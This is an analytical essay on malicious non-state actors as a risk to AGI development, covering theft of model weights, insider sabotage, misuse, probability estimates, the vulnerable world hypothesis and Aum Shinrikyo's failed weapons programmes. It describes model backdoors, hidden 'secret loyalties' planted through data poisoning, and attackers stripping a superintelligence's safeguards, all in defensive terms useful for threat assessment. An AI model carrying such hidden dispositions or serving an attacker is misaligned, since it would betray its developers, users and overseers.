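# Malicious non-state actors as a risk in the development of artificial general intelligence

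## Who non-state actors are and how they could affect advanced AI

Malicious non-state actors are people and groups who do not work for a government and who intend to do harm or are willing to do it for gain. They might steal a powerful AI system, damage the effort to build one, or use a working one against other people. In April 2026, members of a private Discord group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

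### The basic terms

In international relations, "non-state actor" covers almost any influential body outside government, including trade unions, churches and multinational companies. A discussion of AI risk needs a narrower definition, in which a non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. This definition excludes the companies that build AI, but includes employees who act against those companies. Such an actor is malicious if it wants to hurt people, or will knowingly do them serious harm for money, power or a cause.

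State and non-state actors are hard to separate in practice. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with AI models, points out that an insider becomes part of a state threat once a foreign intelligence service recruits him. Outsiders often cannot tell whether that has happened. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. The criminal complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with the recordings (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). A private motive and a foreign sponsor both remain possible.

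Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI to be capable of any intellectual task a human can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier last year may not be there today.

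A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Developers spend enormous sums on the training that produces them, but anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) stresses that this decision is irreversible, because after release the developer can no longer update filters, watch for abuse or switch the system off. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed models by six months to a year. On that estimate, a capability that only a few companies control today will be available to everyone fairly soon, even if nobody steals the weights.

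The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Nearly all the evidence on malicious actors concerns these models or weaker ones, so any conclusion about AGI is an extrapolation.

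### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Theft means taking weights, research secrets or access to a model without permission. A developer that discovers stolen access can shut it off, but someone who has copied the weights can run the model on other computers indefinitely and remove the restraints the developer trained into it. The Discord group had only access, through a contractor's environment, and Anthropic found no sign that the intrusion had reached its core systems, according to The Next Web.

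Sabotage means damaging AI development, either by corrupting a model or by attacking the facilities and people behind it. Banerjee and Aarne use the word only for corruption that makes a model less capable, and they expect ordinary performance tests to catch most of it. They worry more about what they call subversion, where the model comes to serve the attacker. The simpler form is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The more ambitious form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations. An outsider can try to corrupt a model through data poisoning, planting material on public websites in the hope that a developer will train on it, but cannot control whether it gets past the developer's filters. An insider who can reach the private data used in later stages of training is much more likely to succeed.

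Misuse means using a working AI system to cause harm, however the user obtained it.

Information security has a standard way to classify threats, by whether they compromise confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with data or systems) or availability (systems run when people need them). Banerjee and Aarne apply this triad to AI. Theft and sabotage fit it fairly well, since stealing weights breaches confidentiality, corrupting a model breaches integrity, and knocking out a data centre breaches availability. Violence against a researcher fits only loosely, because the triad describes data and systems. Banerjee and Aarne also observe that companies already protect availability, because outages cost them revenue, while integrity gets the least attention.

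Misuse falls outside the security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fraudster with a paid account who persuades a chatbot to write scam letters has stolen nothing, and the model remains as secret, intact and available as its developer intended. The failure is in a safeguard, such as a refusal, a filter or an account check, meant to stop the model from helping with harm. Better security is therefore not enough to prevent misuse, since a company could protect its weights perfectly and still sell access to someone planning a poisoning. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards themselves.

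*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, and will probably not develop frontier systems of their own. If that is right, misuse of existing systems is by far their most likely route to causing harm with AI. It is harder to judge how much a model adds to what a group could already do.

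### The kinds of actor

The table matches seven types of actor to the routes that suit them. The matches are judgements about motive and means, and one person can fit more than one type.

| Actor | What they want | Route that suits them | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist organisations | Political or religious change through fear; survival against military pressure | Misuse; crude data poisoning | Limited budgets and skills, and usable models are easy to get |
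| Apocalyptic groups | The end of humanity or of the present order | Misuse; theft if public models fall short | Only a very capable system would serve the aim |
| Militants opposed to technology | To stop or slow AI | Sabotage, mainly physical | Data centres and executives are visible targets |
| Organised criminals | Money | Misuse for fraud and hacking; theft for sale or ransom | Corrupting a model pays poorly |
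| Hobbyist hackers | Curiosity, status among peers | Theft of access | Getting in is itself the reward |
| Lone attackers | Revenge, notoriety or a cause | Misuse for planning; physical sabotage | They have no organisation to supply expertise |
| Insiders | Money, ideology, a grievance, or service to an outside party | Theft; corruption of training | They hold legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak |

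Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main suspects for corrupting models because ransomware offers a similar return with less trouble. In their example, a gang poisons a model so that it favours certain shares, buys the shares first and profits when investors follow the advice. The gang would have to guess how far the model sways real trades, get its timing right and escape the regulators. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorist organisations moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, but less likely than states to succeed. They also rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt one. Prosecution deters insiders, but those who do act are much better placed to succeed. These ratings are the two researchers' own assessments and are not based on a count of attempts.

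The insider row covers several kinds of people. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes workers displaced or devalued by automation from disenchanted AI researchers who act out of moral injury. Banerjee and Aarne add executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business. A chief executive who secretly makes a company's model serve his own ends is hard to classify, because he largely controls the firm he is betraying. His case has more in common with the danger from AI companies than with a terrorist plot.

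A label such as "terrorist" is also a poor guide to ability. RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers on five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He had surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little consistency in whom they were guarding against. Magic, a coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's policy mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers", while Nvidia's and Cohere's policies describe no attacker for weapons or hacking risks. A test result that reassures a company about a novice may not apply to a funded team with a year to spend, so a developer that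 has not specified the attacker cannot say what its tests have ruled out.

### Malice, leaking and protest

Many people break into AI companies' systems, or oppose what the companies do, but don't belong in the table's more alarming rows. The Discord users reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks (The Decoder, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). In September 2026, cybersecurity researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's code repository, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). Incidents like these are evidence that the systems were vulnerable, but they don't reliably indicate how many malicious people are trying to break in.

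A well-meaning leaker is harder to classify. An employee might publish a model's weights because he thinks no company should hold so much power. He intends no harm, but anyone who does can then download them, and the release can't be undone. He is as serious a security problem as a thief, but estimates of the number of malicious actors should not include him.

*Beyond Misuse* also describes a type between protester and attacker, the demonstrative attacker, who breaches a site to prove that it is badly protected. The precedent is Greenpeace France, which crashed a Superman-shaped drone into a building at the Bugey nuclear plant in July 2018. Within days, a French parliamentary inquiry flagged the security failings.

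Peaceful opponents are a separate and far larger group. *Beyond Misuse* cites a count by the monitoring project Data Center Watch, which found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of data centre projects between March and June 2025. By comparison, there have been a handful of violent incidents, including the April 2026 attacks on the homes of OpenAI's chief executive and an Indianapolis councilman. The article warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, partly because many of the grievances are legitimate and partly because policing them as a security threat would probably produce more violence. The industry's own rhetoric may also contribute to extremism. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation.

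### Direct cause and risk factor

A non-state actor could in principle cause a catastrophe directly, for instance by using an AGI to design and release a pathogen. It could also be a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of a catastrophe without having to cause one alone. For example, criminals might steal a frontier model's weights and sell them to a government that was well behind in the race to build AGI, leaving the leading country less time to be careful. Or militants might bomb a data centre, and its owners' government might blame a rival state. Neither group would need much technical skill or any desire to cause a catastrophe.

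After the Discord episode, David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China had already breached it. He inferred this from how easily the group got in, but his reasoning shows why a minor intrusion can matter to people who mainly fear states.

Almost anything raises the risk of catastrophe a little, so the useful questions are how much it does so and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. In a Hudson Institute paper on the Islamic State's innovation, Broekaert and Clarke find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but adds only moderately to the more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time. An assessment that looked only for a single decisive attack would miss these cumulative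 effects.

### What the evidence can show

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI advances quickly but evidence of its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. The dilemma is especially difficult for risks from non-state actors, because there has never been an AGI for them to steal or misuse.

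Researchers can use theoretical arguments to establish which routes to disaster are coherent and what each would require, but not how often they would happen. The history of groups that sought mass destruction shows what they wanted and where they failed, though the cases are few and mostly predate useful AI. Security analysts can compare the resources an attack requires with those a group could gather, but this comparison doesn't show whether anyone will try.

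Experiments can measure a single step, such as how little poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model, or how much better novices do at a laboratory task with AI than with web search. Zhang notes that results from the novice studies depend heavily on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks chosen. He also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who warned Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

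Recorded incidents prove that something has happened at least once, but they include only what someone noticed and disclosed. Experts can compare non-state actors with states and companies, which no experiment does, but their judgement is only as good as the other evidence they have.

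## Theoretical arguments for and against taking the threat seriously

### An estimate of one in eight

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* (2021) gives a numerical estimate of the danger from malicious outsiders. The user keti-1 posted it on 25 April to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI. Keti-1 begins with the sort of person who becomes a mass shooter. Such a person wants others to suffer and will sacrifice a great deal to make that happen, but kills only a tiny share of humanity. With an AGI, the same person could do vastly more harm. Keti-1 assumes a hard takeoff, in which the first AGI gains power so quickly that whoever controls it soon outclasses everyone else, and asks how likely a malicious person is to end up in control.

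The estimate multiplies three conditions. There must be at least one malicious actor, at least one such actor must acquire the code for the AGI, and at least one of those who acquire it must manage to establish a singleton, meaning a single power that dominates the world. Keti-1 thought each condition about as likely to be true as false and gave each a probability of 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 1/8

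The figure assumes a hard takeoff. For someone who gives that a 20% chance, the risk falls to 2.5%, plus whatever risk remains if progress is slower.

If an author assigns a probability of 0.5 to every uncertain step, the estimate depends on how many steps the author lists, and a long enough list will make any outcome look negligible. For example, "acquires the code" could be split into getting inside the company and getting the files out unnoticed. If each of those also seems about as likely as not, the estimate falls to 1/16, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

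A single chain of conditions can also understate the risk by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, draws a branching tree instead. A malicious group might build its own AGI without breaking any law. It might steal the decisive inputs from the leading laboratory, or buy them from a criminal who had already stolen them. A malicious person might also take over the laboratory's own system, as a key employee, an official with power over the company, or a hacker. Any one of these routes would be enough, so each additional route raises the total probability. Buhler gives no probabilities, but five independent routes with a 2% chance each would together give a chance of nearly 10%.

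The three factors should also be treated separately, because 0.5 is wrong for each in a different way. If a malicious actor is anyone who wants humanity destroyed, the first probability should be close to 1. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) considers it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. If the term covers only people who are also disciplined, technically able and willing to spend years on the project, 0.5 may be too high.

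On the second factor, keti-1 points out that much AI research is public, that a malicious person could join a laboratory by behaving decently, and that thieves might break into buildings or coerce staff. Ordinary cybercriminals avoid burglary and coercion as too dangerous, so a company that prepares only for cybercriminals could be vulnerable to both. These are sensible observations about what is possible, but the probability depends on how well each company guards its files. The public research also matters less than it seemed to in 2021, because a frontier model now takes enormous computing power to train. Someone who knows the method still has to pay for that computing power, so a thief would want the weights.

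The post's third factor rests on the unexamined assumption that the AGI would obey the thief. Keti-1 expects malicious actors to gain time by skipping safety checks, but those checks are partly how a developer finds out whether a system follows instructions. Someone who wants to kill everyone may not care whether it does, but someone who wants to rule the world needs it to, and is therefore in much the same position as an honest developer but has less money.

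Values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three factors are no better grounded than keti-1's, but their product is one in a thousand, which is 125 times smaller. The post is a useful list of things that would have to go wrong, but its 1/8 should carry almost no weight as a forecast.

### Wanting to, and being able to

Replies to the post dispute the first two factors. One commenter cites *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that most terrorists are incompetent and impulsive, prepare badly, and favour difficult methods such as bombing over simpler ones that would kill more people. The most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero. A companion essay, *Terrorism is not about Terror*, concludes that terrorism is largely a form of socialising or status-seeking. The commenter infers that if many people wanted to cause as much suffering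 as possible, some would already be using the deadlier methods. Since hardly anyone does, the commenter sees little reason to expect people to turn to AGI for that purpose.

Keti-1 answered that the discussion should focus on people who value hurting others for its own sake rather than on terrorists. Such people would be worse, Keti-1 argued, because most terrorists want some political change, and a terrorist with an AGI might impose that change and then stop. Another commenter replied that almost no mass shooters have such an abstract aim, citing a study for the US Department of Justice that found a recurring combination of a violent and traumatic background, a short-term crisis and easy access to guns. Keti-1 conceded the point but argued that it might take only one such person among eight billion, and that we cannot use history to rule that person out because individuals have almost never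 had the means to destroy the world.

That last reply is only partly convincing. Nobody has had the chance to kill billions, but plenty of people have had the chance to kill far more than they did, and it would be odd if someone who passed up the smaller atrocity were eager for the larger one. How much AI adds to the threat depends largely on why the death toll has been so low. AI changes little if few people want mass death, but if a fair number want it and fail through incompetence, a system that plans carefully for them would remove the protection their incompetence has given everyone else. Gwern's evidence fits both explanations, and both are probably part of the reason.

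A third critic accepted that malice was common but doubted that malicious people could get access to an AGI. This commenter guessed that perhaps 1% of people would act malevolently if given an AGI, but thought nearly all of them had no realistic way of getting one, with perhaps a few hundred exceptions worldwide. A member of the core development team might have a 50% chance, and a rich, corrupt businessman perhaps 1%. The commenter then estimated the odds of an imaginary attempt of their own, starting from an acquaintance with Elon Musk's assistant: a 1% chance of meeting Musk, 0.5% of becoming a trusted ally, 2% that Musk would be first to AGI and 5% that the betrayal would work, which multiply to one in 20 million. The commenter thought total dedication might raise this to one in 10,000, but that hiring a hacker would not help, since the hacker would have every reason to keep the AGI.

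Keti-1 thought a motivated person could learn to hack over many years, and that defenders have to close every opening because an attacker needs only one. The critic and keti-1 were partly discussing different people, since the critic meant the average person with bad intentions and keti-1 meant only those who would devote their lives to the project.

The idea of a dangerous actor combines preferences, willingness and resources. Preferences are what the actor wants, and how close the world would be to catastrophe if they got it. Some people want human extinction. Others want a large war, which would make extinction more likely, and many want something ordinary, such as winning an election, that becomes dangerous only when they want it too much. Willingness is how far an actor will go, which is separate from preferences because many people hold horrifying views and never act on them. Resources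 are the money, skill, computing power and access an actor needs to make an attempt.

A high score on one of these does not make up for a very low score on another. The Discord users who reached Mythos had access but apparently no wish to do harm, while a lonely misanthrope with no technical skill has the wish but not the access. Resources can also change much faster than the other two. A group may find a patron, computing may get cheaper, or one successful infiltration may give a small group something it could never have built itself. An assessment based on extremist groups' current resources can therefore go out of date even if their beliefs don't change.

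Preferences and resources are also not independent. According to *Risks from malevolent actors*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits seem more likely than average to reach positions of power in government and industry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* accordingly discusses dictators at length. A search for people who combine malice with the means to control an AGI should therefore include those already in power as well as outsiders.

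### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Academic philosophy has examined more carefully the idea that one person in eight billion might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

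His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists in 1933 could not have known this. If the easy method had worked, the secret would eventually have got out. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen.

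According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

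How many malicious actors it would take to devastate civilisation depends on how destructive the technology is. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in such a world, although a well-funded group like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would be much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

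Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He argues that nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range covering three orders of magnitude and 5% of one covering six.

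The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the residual as more or less given. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, political repression creates some of the people Bostrom fears, and the surveillance that would catch them could create more. A novel is weak support for a causal claim, but it is hard to dispute that how societies treat people affects the number of would-be destroyers.

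Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such destructive capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arise, and sees a continuum of positions between the two. Nielsen also notes that whether a simple recipe for ruin exists depends on more than physics. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems can handle it. This leaves more room for defence than Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests, since a society can change which technologies would devastate it.

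An AGI would fit Bostrom's pattern only if many people could get one and use it destructively. At first, only its builders would have it. Bostrom's own remarks about superintelligent AI concern a different danger, a race in which a developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. That danger comes from ordinary incentives among powerful organisations and doesn't require an apocalyptic residual. The pattern fits better as the technology spreads. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that if many people hold a tool that can be catastrophically harmful, it might take only one of them to devastate society.

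Bostrom's paper has more practical value for the period when a dangerous technology still requires special equipment and expertise. The people able to misuse it are then few enough for an employer to identify, and Bostrom thinks screening them more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk. He has biology laboratories in mind, but an AI company with the first AGI would be in a similar position.

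### Many small chances

The argument from large numbers rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose N people each have the same small probability p of doing something catastrophic, and that their actions are independent. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 actors each have an independent 0.001 probability of acting, the probability that at least one acts is 9.5%. If each has a probability of 0.00001, it is about 0.1%. For N actors who each have probability p, the risk is roughly Np when Np is small, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. Bostrom notes that for any fixed p above zero, the risk approaches certainty as N grows. At p = 0.001, it reaches 50% with 693 actors.

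If one person in 10,000 is hostile, the formula gives a 26% chance that an AI company with 3,000 staff employs at least one hostile person. Small changes in these assumptions change the result substantially.

| People counted | Share who are hostile | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

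Nobody has measured the share of AI company staff who are hostile in the relevant sense, so the choice between the first three rows is guesswork. The last row shows what happens if only 300 of the staff can reach the model's weights, a number the company can control. A hostile employee may also never manage a theft. If one hostile insider in 50 would succeed, the chance of a successful theft in the last row is about 0.06%. But N should include everyone who works at the company while the secret is worth stealing. A firm that keeps 3,000 staff but replaces a fifth of them every year will have employed about 6,000 people after five years, which raises the chance of having employed at least one hostile person from 26% to 45%.

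A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats would-be attackers as independent, when a war, a wave of dismissals or a persuasive manifesto can motivate many of them at once. Bostrom himself expects a first attack to make later ones more likely, since it would show that such attacks are possible. Attackers also face the same obstacles, so one well-designed control may stop all 100 of them, or one undiscovered flaw may let them all in.

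For example, suppose 100 actors still have an average probability of success of 0.001, but there is a 90% chance that the defences are sound and nobody can succeed, and a 10% chance that they are flawed and each actor has a 0.01 probability of success. The chance of at least one success falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of three or more rises roughly fiftyfold, from about 0.015% to 0.8%. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate the danger if one success is enough for catastrophe, but can badly understate it if catastrophe takes several separate attacks, as in Bostrom's story of the easy bombs.

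Attackers and defenders also learn from failed attempts. The company may tighten its controls, which lowers p for later attackers, or other attackers may study the failure and avoid repeating it. Someone who wants the weights also has a reason to apply for a job at an AI company, so the share of hostile people could be well above the population's share among applicants, whereas the insider example assumes they arrive by chance. Screening lowers the share who are hired, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

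p should also be lower for more terrible acts. Bostrom compares the residual with malicious hackers, who act from curiosity and ideology as well as greed, but acknowledges that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to break into a computer. An estimate of p based on hacking or fraud would therefore be much too high for an attempt to end civilisation.

### Attack, spoiling and systemic harm

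Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study unconventional weapons and terrorism, ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse of civilisation. They accept the argument from large numbers as it applies to individual motives, but are somewhat reassured that an individual would find the task far harder than a group would. The members of a group usually have to share a motive, and few ideologies call for the end of the world.

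They describe three pathways. The most obvious is an existential attack. Terrorists could cause the catastrophe themselves, for instance with an engineered pathogen, or trick states into causing it, perhaps by staging an attack that one nuclear power blames on another. This would take extraordinary capability, or extraordinary luck in how governments respond.

An existential spoiler is an attack on the measures that protect humanity from some other danger. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur inside the space agency could doom humanity without directly harming anyone. For AI, Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of removing the safeguards around a superintelligent system. They think the skills for this kind of sabotage would not be unusual among terrorist organisations, or even lone actors. But a spoiler works only if a catastrophe is already close and the protective measure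 has no substitute. If terrorists disrupt a summit, for example, governments can hold another one.

Systemic harm is an unintended result of ordinary terrorism. An attack might lead governments to ban research that they later need, or draw money and attention away from larger dangers. It might also provoke an overreaction, even if the terrorists know nothing about AI. In one example, a state hastily removes a superintelligent AI's safeguards and sends it to hunt down a terrorist group, and the AI then becomes the threat.

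Across the three pathways, the less skill an attack requires, the more it depends on circumstances, as with an assassination that happens to start a great-power war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Their ratings, which they call preliminary, come from their own reasoning about each pathway. They also admit that the available cases are all failures, and a successful attack might look quite different.

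Kallenborn and Ackerman's verdict does not contradict keti-1's 1/8, because the two concern different situations. Keti-1 assumed that an AGI existed and that a hard takeoff was under way. Kallenborn and Ackerman were judging the years after 2023, and they put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero because there was no such system to steal. They expected the risk to rise as soon as someone built one. By their definition, superintelligence is an AI better than people at every cognitive task. No one has built one yet, but AI has moved much closer to it since they wrote.

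They left open whether creating a superintelligence would take a huge data centre or just a laptop and a cloud connection, and said that terrorists would find the first much harder. So far, training the most advanced models has required data centres, which supports their scepticism about terrorists building such a system from scratch. This requirement protects much less against theft, because running a copy of a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it.

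They also worried about a radicalised scientist who could easily build a superintelligence once inside the right facility. Training a frontier model takes large teams and conspicuous spending, so a lone employee would struggle to do it in secret. Copying or corrupting a model that colleagues have already built is a more realistic danger. Their premise that terrorists would ignore safety standards still holds, and open-weight models have made those standards easier to ignore.

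The weakest premise in the case against taking the threat seriously is that attackers need accomplices and would struggle to recruit fellow fanatics. This premise is less secure than it was in 2023. Lone attackers have needed accomplices partly because no single person has all the necessary skills. AI agents that can do a day's skilled work without supervision could fill some of those gaps, and they would not have to share the attacker's ideology. However, the agents might refuse to help, and they cannot yet replace a person with practical laboratory skills.

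The threat also depends on how existential harm is defined. Some scholars count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but never recover its prospects. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that this definition considerably widens the range of actors who might pose a threat. Few people want everyone dead, but many throughout history have wanted to rule, and such a person would want an AI that obeyed him.

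### Whether a thief could outrun everyone else

A thief would have to win a race against the company he stole from, its competitors and several governments to take over the world. Buhler makes it an explicit condition that no other AGI immediately overpowers the malicious group's AGI. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* gives three reasons why a thief might win.

Keti-1 first argues that criminals can rent or assemble botnets, networks of hijacked computers, for far less than the hardware would cost to buy, so a malicious actor might briefly have more processing power than the AI laboratories. This argument is now weaker, because developers train frontier models on specialised chips that exchange data constantly over very fast links, and a million household computers connected over the internet are a poor substitute. Keti-1 also suggests that a malicious actor could prepare by, for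 instance, supplying the AGI with raw materials and physics textbooks to help it develop nanotechnology quickly. The textbooks would give the actor no advantage, because developers already train their models on a great deal of scientific writing, but a hidden stock of equipment might.

The remaining reason, that a malicious actor would skip safety testing, is the best of the three. Suppose a company finishes training an AGI and spends 40 days testing it before putting it to work. A thief who copied the weights on the first day could use the system throughout the tests. If he had a hundredth of the company's computing power, and progress were proportional to computing power, he would do less than half a day's worth of the company's work in that time. If progress rose only with the square root of computing power, he would do four days' worth. Either way, the company could overtake him soon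 after it started, if it noticed the theft and was willing to cut its tests short. Having to cut the tests short is worrying, because the theft would then have pushed a careful developer into being less careful.

A hard takeoff makes a short lead more valuable, but the developer normally has that lead because it has the system first. In a slower takeoff, several organisations would have comparable systems, and a thief with an old copy of one could not dominate the rest. So a thief could take over only if the takeoff were very fast, the theft happened during a pause, the AI obeyed the thief, and rivals failed to react. An insider who could hold back or redirect the company's own system would avoid most of these difficulties.

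An attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't have to stay ahead of anyone. He needs one weakness that defenders have not yet closed. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as a period that starts with a discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable, and he warns that for some weapons protection may never come. The attacker may not need to steal anything. *AI and Cheap Weapons* uses the term "Proliferation by Default" for the process by which help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons comes within reach of non-state actors as capable AI gets cheaper.

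Better-funded defenders get each capability first, and Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models take six months to a year to catch up. This head start helps much less against pathogens than against hacking tools. Software companies can use a new model to find flaws and release fixes within weeks, though many users will be slow to install them. Developing a vaccine or fitting public buildings with better air filters takes much longer.

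## The historical record of groups that sought mass destruction

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group to have sought mass destruction. It had money, scientists and land, and the police gave it little attention for years. Its two worst attacks killed 22 people.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara predicted in 1985 an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable but that members would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

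Kallenborn and Ackerman describe Asahara's plan to incite an apocalyptic war from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), Aum expected to become the supreme power in Japan. That plan required weapons the cult could survive using, so an AI that killed everyone would have been no use to it.

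The violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Some months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed most of the serious crimes, and Bleek thinks their shared guilt made it hard for them to leave. Lower-ranking members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

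This history weakens the argument that someone who wants mass destruction cannot find enough accomplices who share that goal. Aum attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose, and only later turned a few of them into killers.

Senate investigators estimated that Aum Shinrikyo had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. Senator Sam Nunn said the money came from followers who handed over their property, and that Aum was recruiting in Russia, where many Soviet scientists had lost their jobs (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*). Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons* puts the number of recruited scientists at about 300. Even if that is right, it is a poor measure of the weapons effort, because only a few people worked on it. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology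 and had little practical experience with bacteria.

In 1990 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and produced an enormous quantity of liquid that had no effect on mice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of poisoning. Aum still sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice.

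The cult turned to anthrax in 1992, apparently using a harmless vaccine strain. When it sprayed the anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that Aum never had a dangerous organism, and that it would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had found one.

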